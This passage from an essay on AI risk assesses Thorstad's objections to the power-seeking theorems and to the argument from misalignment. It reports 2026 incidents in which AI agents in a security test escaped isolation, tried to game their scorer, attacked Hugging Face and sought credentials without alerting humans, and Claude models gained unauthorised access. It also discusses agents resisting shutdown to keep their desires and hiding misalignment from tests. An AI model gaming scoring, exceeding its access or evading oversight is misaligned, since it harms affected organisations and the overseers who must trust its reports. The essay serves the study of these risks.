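Thorstad uses this way of counting to argue against its inventors. In a simplified version of the example, a patient agent can settle in shutdown or in one of three other states. If every ordering of the four rewards is equally likely, the agent prefers shutdown in 1 case out of 4. A second version replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of 97 linked states that the agent can never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent now has 100 places to settle, and it prefers a Dreamland state in 97 cases out of 100.

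Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. Thorstad replies that developers could then easily remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 97 states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means giving up the method of counting states. If 97 harmless states deserve no more weight than one, the number of states alone can't show that agents will avoid shutdown.

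The first answer is better than Thorstad allows, because his remedy works only inside the model, where nobody can interrupt an agent in Dreamland. A real system that wanted to count sheep forever would need electricity and working computers, and might want to stop people from switching them off.

Turner and colleagues could reply to the second answer too, by counting kinds of state. If Dreamland is one kind and the other three resting states are three more, the figure is again 1 in 4. Turner has explored something similar, with rewards that depend only on certain features of a state. But this approach requires deciding which differences matter. If the three states outside Dreamland are also much alike, there are only two kinds, and the figure becomes 1 in 2. The theorem holds however the states are divided, so it can't settle which division fits a real AI system. I see no way to settle that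 without assuming something about what real systems care about, which is the kind of assumption the theorem was meant to avoid.

### Thorstad's other objections

Dreamland illustrates one of five challenges in the 2024 paper, which Thorstad calls *threat durability*. The challenge is that a danger poses little threat if developers can easily fix it. Thorstad also suggests simple fixes for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent, such as having it ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic. This challenge is weaker than it looks, because a fix that is easy to write into a formal model may be hard to train into a real system.

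Thorstad's *premise shifting* objection is much stronger. He argues that the theorems support claims other than the one the argument from power-seeking needs. An agent that already wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to resist shutdown, but that doesn't show that many agents want to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

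The theorems' definition of power widens the gap. An agent has power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad notes that an agent seeking power could be seeking the best position from which to help humanity or save the whales. It could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best.

Even within the model, more power does not always make an act more likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one act leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This is a simple mathematical example of Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue.

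Thorstad uses *designer neutrality* to mean that the theorems contain almost no information about the people who build the agent. He wants to know what will happen given the choices that designers are likely to make, but counting every relabelling equally shows only what might happen if nobody used any judgment. Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They write that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

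In 2026 Thorstad developed this into a further objection, the *motivational inertness* of involutions. An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from what it would do with permuted values. Those permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most permutations favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

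This objection and premise shifting are the strongest of the six. Suppose that training gave an AI system the intended arrangement of values 99% of the time. The count over all the other arrangements would then bear only on the remaining 1%. It might still be useful there if errors in training worked like random relabellings, since most of them would then produce systems that avoid shutdown, but someone would have to show that errors do work like that. An error could instead make a small change, such as causing a system to value green tea slightly too much, whereas a relabelling can swap the value of human survival with that of human extinction.

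Thorstad's two remaining challenges add less. The *wise fool* problem is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity, yet simple enough to describe with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to maximise rewards. Thorstad argues that this framework captures only a small part of human thinking, and presumably even less of a superintelligence's. But an agent that always finds the best plan is hardly foolish, and a reward function can represent generous aims as well as stupid ones. The *amorality* problem is that the agents in these models lack moral understanding or moral motivation. Thorstad cites good evidence that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, but this doesn't settle whether they would be motivated by them. A system could know that people would object to what it was doing and still do it. The model does include agents with moral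 motivation, but only as a few relabellings among many, so this objection is again about the counting.

### What the theorems' authors say

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They warned that real agents often can't see the whole state of the world, and that training rarely produces an optimal agent. So Thorstad is partly arguing against a use of the theorem that Turner and colleagues had disclaimed, although they also wrote that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could.

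The 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, addressed some of these limits. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally and showed that similar tendencies arise in many retargetable decision-makers, meaning those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some setting. They speculated that the reward function would be such a setting for an AI system, because different reward functions would train different internal goals into it. Thorstad replies that this step needs its own argument.

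Turner himself later came to doubt the step. He now thinks it is a serious misconception to treat a reward function as specifying what a trained system wants, and that the original paper made this mistake in an especially strong form. In his view, rewards during training mainly determine how strongly each experience changes the system. If he is right, relabelling the rewards is not the same as relabelling the goals, and the theorem is less applicable to real AI than even Thorstad's objections imply. Turner still thinks the later results are informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision will produce.

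Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took the work in a more promising direction in 2023, arguing that power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents. Thorstad lists their paper among the results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and says that his remarks should carry over to many theorems of this family. But he never examines the paper in detail. This is a gap in his critique, because a theorem about trained agents is the natural place to look for an answer to his complaint that Turner's model leaves out training.

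### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns each way the world could go a random number representing how much Sia would like it. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. Gallow then proves that, for any two acts available in a one-off choice, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one to the other.

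This is a much weaker kind of convergence than Tarsney found for nearly absolute power, mainly because Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome. If she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop to conquer humanity, even if conquest would let her calculate more digits later.

Gallow does find three biases. The first favours acts that leave less to chance, and it appears when there are at least three options. If an act has one certain result, its expected value varies as much as a single random draw. If an act could have many results, its expected value is an average of many draws, so it usually falls near the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

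Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first prize. She compares one random number with the larger of two others. If all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

For much the same reason, she tends to make choices that allow her more choices later. Gallow warns that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would increase her choices, since other people tend to create decisions for one another.

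Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome. Thorstad draws the same lesson from him, that nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a dangerous way without substantive assumptions about what they are like and how they learn. But Gallow's results are less reassuring than this suggests. A Sia who is keen to keep her desires may resist people who want to shut her down and change them. Gallow also proves that when she has n options, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. If she has four options and one is to seize control of the world, the chance that she does so is at least 12.5%. Real agents have far more options, which makes this minimum tiny, but the actual chance could be higher. To be confident that an AI system will not seize power, Thorstad therefore also needs an assumption about training,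 namely that it produces desires that are far from random.

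## How badly misaligned would AI systems have to be?

Most people who worry about power-seeking AI don't think its goals will be random. They think training will give some AI systems bad goals, and that systems with bad goals will seek power. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. He finds it in Carlsmith's report, among other places, and reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Misaligned Deployment: humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
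2. Misaligned Disempowerment: misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.
3. Therefore, a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things to that degree. (This is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.)

Thorstad objects that the two premises need different kinds of misalignment. The usual definitions count any unwanted goal, so a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The first premise is almost certainly true under this weak definition, but there is no reason to believe the second, because such a small error in values doesn't usually lead to world domination. A stronger definition makes the second premise plausible, but then proponents of the argument have to show that developers will deploy systems that are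 so badly misaligned.

### Two degrees of misalignment that might be enough

Thorstad suggests two stronger senses of misalignment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent considers some kinds of human disempowerment significantly less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

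Underweighting is not always enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a system ought to value human disempowerment at −1,000,000 but values it at −10,000. Despite this hundredfold error, it has no reason to take over unless it would gain more than 10,000 by doing so. Another system might value disempowerment correctly and take over anyway because it expected to gain 2,000,000 of something else. Whether a system has reason to take over depends on how the loss compares with the gain, and only rapid swamping is defined by that comparison.

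The comparison also depends on what the system can achieve, even when its values stay the same. Suppose a system values each extra cup of green tea at 1 and human disempowerment at minus one trillion. If it can only persuade a few thousand people to drink more tea, it will never come close to making up the loss. If it could run the world and have eight billion people each drink one more cup a day, it would make up the loss in 125 days.

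Thorstad is right that a small error need not be dangerous, but an error that is harmless in a weak system could be dangerous in a strong one. Much depends on whether more tea always adds value or the value levels off, as it does for people.

### Mis-specified rewards and the GPT-4o test

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect severe misalignment. One is that developers can't write down exactly what people value, so they reward AI systems for something easier to measure. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a more alarming case, where people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once.

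Thorstad replies that this worry would be natural if developers had to program goals as simple formulas, but that language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, already understand instructions much better than that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered no, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

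This is a good answer to Russell's story, which depends on a system taking its instructions absurdly literally, but a weaker one to the general problem of mis-specified rewards. Thorstad gave GPT-4o a careless instruction in conversation, whereas a mis-specified reward distorts what a model learns during training. A model could understand what its developers wanted and still have learned to pursue whatever they measured.

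The test also measures how a model answers a question, which may differ from how an agent acts. GPT-4o had no laboratory, deadline or score to lose, so it gave up nothing by refusing. The question made the right answer obvious, and most fraudsters could pass a similar test about fraud. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us.

Even a sincere answer would mainly show moral understanding, and an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it. Thorstad grants this distinction in the amorality challenge of his 2024 paper, where he says anyone who expects AI systems to lack moral motivation must argue for it. In 2026 he goes further and, following the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, writes that moral understanding makes language models much less prone to exploit badly specified goals.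 But this is a claim about behaviour, and a conversation with GPT-4o is very weak evidence for it.

### Keys, chests and wider training

The second reason to expect severe misalignment is that a goal may work well in training but badly elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and then cut down whole forests in places where trees were less common.

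Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen, but he expects them to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, much as they do in humans. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He adds that no existing example of a goal generalising wrongly "comes close" to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many of these examples depend on very simple systems.

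Wider training should help, because it leaves fewer situations that are unfamiliar to the system. But developers can only simulate a chance to take over the world, and they would most need the system's goals to stay good when the chance was real. A very capable system might also notice whether it was in a simulation. So Thorstad can't assume that good values will carry over to a real chance at takeover just because a system is capable and has seen a great deal of text.

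### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large security test in which AI agents had to break into practice software. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation group METR studied the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

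The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could trick the scoring system. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that about 60 mainly wanted to understand or get at the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It also found that 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing infrastructure. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

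Many agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But METR found that such doubts very rarely limited what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

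The incident badly weakens the inference that a system that understands morality will behave well. The systems involved were far more sophisticated than the key collector, and many of them knew they were doing something wrong. The incident is also fairly good evidence for Goal Pursuit, since agents with different tasks sought access and credentials because they expected these to be useful.

It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and they would have little use for power after passing it. Some of them also held back from particular harms. But they were willing to attack another company for a score, which suggests that they gave the score a great deal of weight and the company very little. This resembles rapid swamping on a small scale. METR's investigation did not cover how much more harm they would have done for the same end.

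METR also did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. The cause matters because Thorstad's claim that no known example comes close was only about goals that generalise wrongly. If OpenAI's training had rewarded high scores however the agents got them, the attack would instead be an example of a mis-specified reward, and his claim could still hold, but only because it did not cover such cases.

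In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the real internet by mistake. These cases are weaker evidence about the models' values than the Hugging Face attack, because a tester may want the model to break into a simulated system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as severe. That is mildly reassuring about how often such incidents happen, though in most of those transcripts the model may not have had the opportunity.

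### Detecting bad goals

The third reason to expect severe misalignment is that people may not notice bad goals in time to correct them. AI systems are hard to interpret, and a system with bad goals may have a reason to hide them. Thorstad doesn't reply to this separately. He accepts that some misalignment will escape detection but says that someone still has to show it would be severe. This is a fair point, since failing to detect misalignment doesn't cause it. But if people can't reliably detect severe misalignment, not having found it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

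Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to make the reassuring case in detail. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive, and that the expected harm from hidden misalignment in particular contexts is low. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the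 report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and relied only on what Anthropic had written, so it did not independently check the underlying evidence.

Part of Anthropic's case is that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't support Thorstad's argument, which is about what AI systems would want, not what they could do. It will also become less reassuring as models become more capable.

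In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani says he is about 90% confident that current AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he is about 80% confident that this will stay true through the first superintelligent systems. Even if both are true, he puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10%, because of what the systems might do on the few remaining inputs. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, but that rare lapses make such systems considerably more likely.

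A system might give human control the right weight almost always but ignore it once in a million requests. Thorstad's two definitions don't fit this possibility very well, because they describe an agent's values as if they were the same in every situation. If the system handled a billion requests a day, it would lapse a thousand times a day. Most lapses would do no harm, and taking over the world would presumably require many coordinated lapses or one that lasted a long time. But GPT-4o could have answered Thorstad sincerely and still been prone to such lapses.

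### Is indifference enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that an AI system could be a mortal threat to people without bearing them any ill will. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a system with many strange desires, perhaps millions, none of which is best satisfied by keeping people alive, happy and free. At least some of these desires have no natural limit, so the system can always use more resources. It would also want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence with which it might have to share those resources.

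In Thorstad's terms, this is the extreme case of catastrophic underweighting. If the system gives no weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, any gain outweighs it. The bank-robbery example then doesn't help, because it depends on scruples the system doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but they think current methods are unlikely to produce one that does, because these methods can lead to an enormous variety of final goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape.

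But AI systems with unpredictable goals need not be indifferent to people. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave well, so they may end up with some concern for people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned. He thought that choosing between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what a median human would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face occasionally showed restraint, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference.

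Yudkowsky and Soares don't need complete indifference, though. If a system has even one desire that never levels off, that desire could outweigh a weak concern for people once the system is powerful enough, as in the green tea example. This version of their argument is harder to dismiss, but it needs a reason to expect such desires, and the events of 2026 provide little. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe that summer's agents as coordinating to acquire resources and internet access. Instrumental convergence would predict this, but the agents wanted those things mainly for a limited purpose, to do well on their tasks.

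Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this way of arguing but still takes misalignment seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the classic argument as the claim that a model trained on many different tasks learns a general tendency to seek power, because gaining power helps with most of them. This version offers an explanation of why a system would actually seek power that is useful to it, a step Thorstad finds missing in Carlsmith's report. But Amodei thinks people have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He especially doubts the hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal with total dedication. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. This is close to Thorstad's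 point that an agent usually has several goals.

Amodei himself worries that AI systems develop many strange behaviours for many different reasons, and that some could be both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines it has read about in science fiction. It might decide that humanity deserves extermination for the way people treat animals, or come to believe that it is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else. It might have a power-hungry personality, without wanting power as a means to anything. He thinks that first principles don't make such outcomes inevitable or even probable, but he considers the risk real and hard to remove.

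Most of Thorstad's critique does not apply to this position, because Amodei does not claim that a wide range of agents would seek power. His argument requires only that one sufficiently capable system go badly wrong. But his examples are speculative, and he gives no estimate of how likely they are. Thorstad could reasonably ask why developers would not notice such a severe fault during testing. Amodei answers that models are known to behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault might not appear until the system was in wide use.
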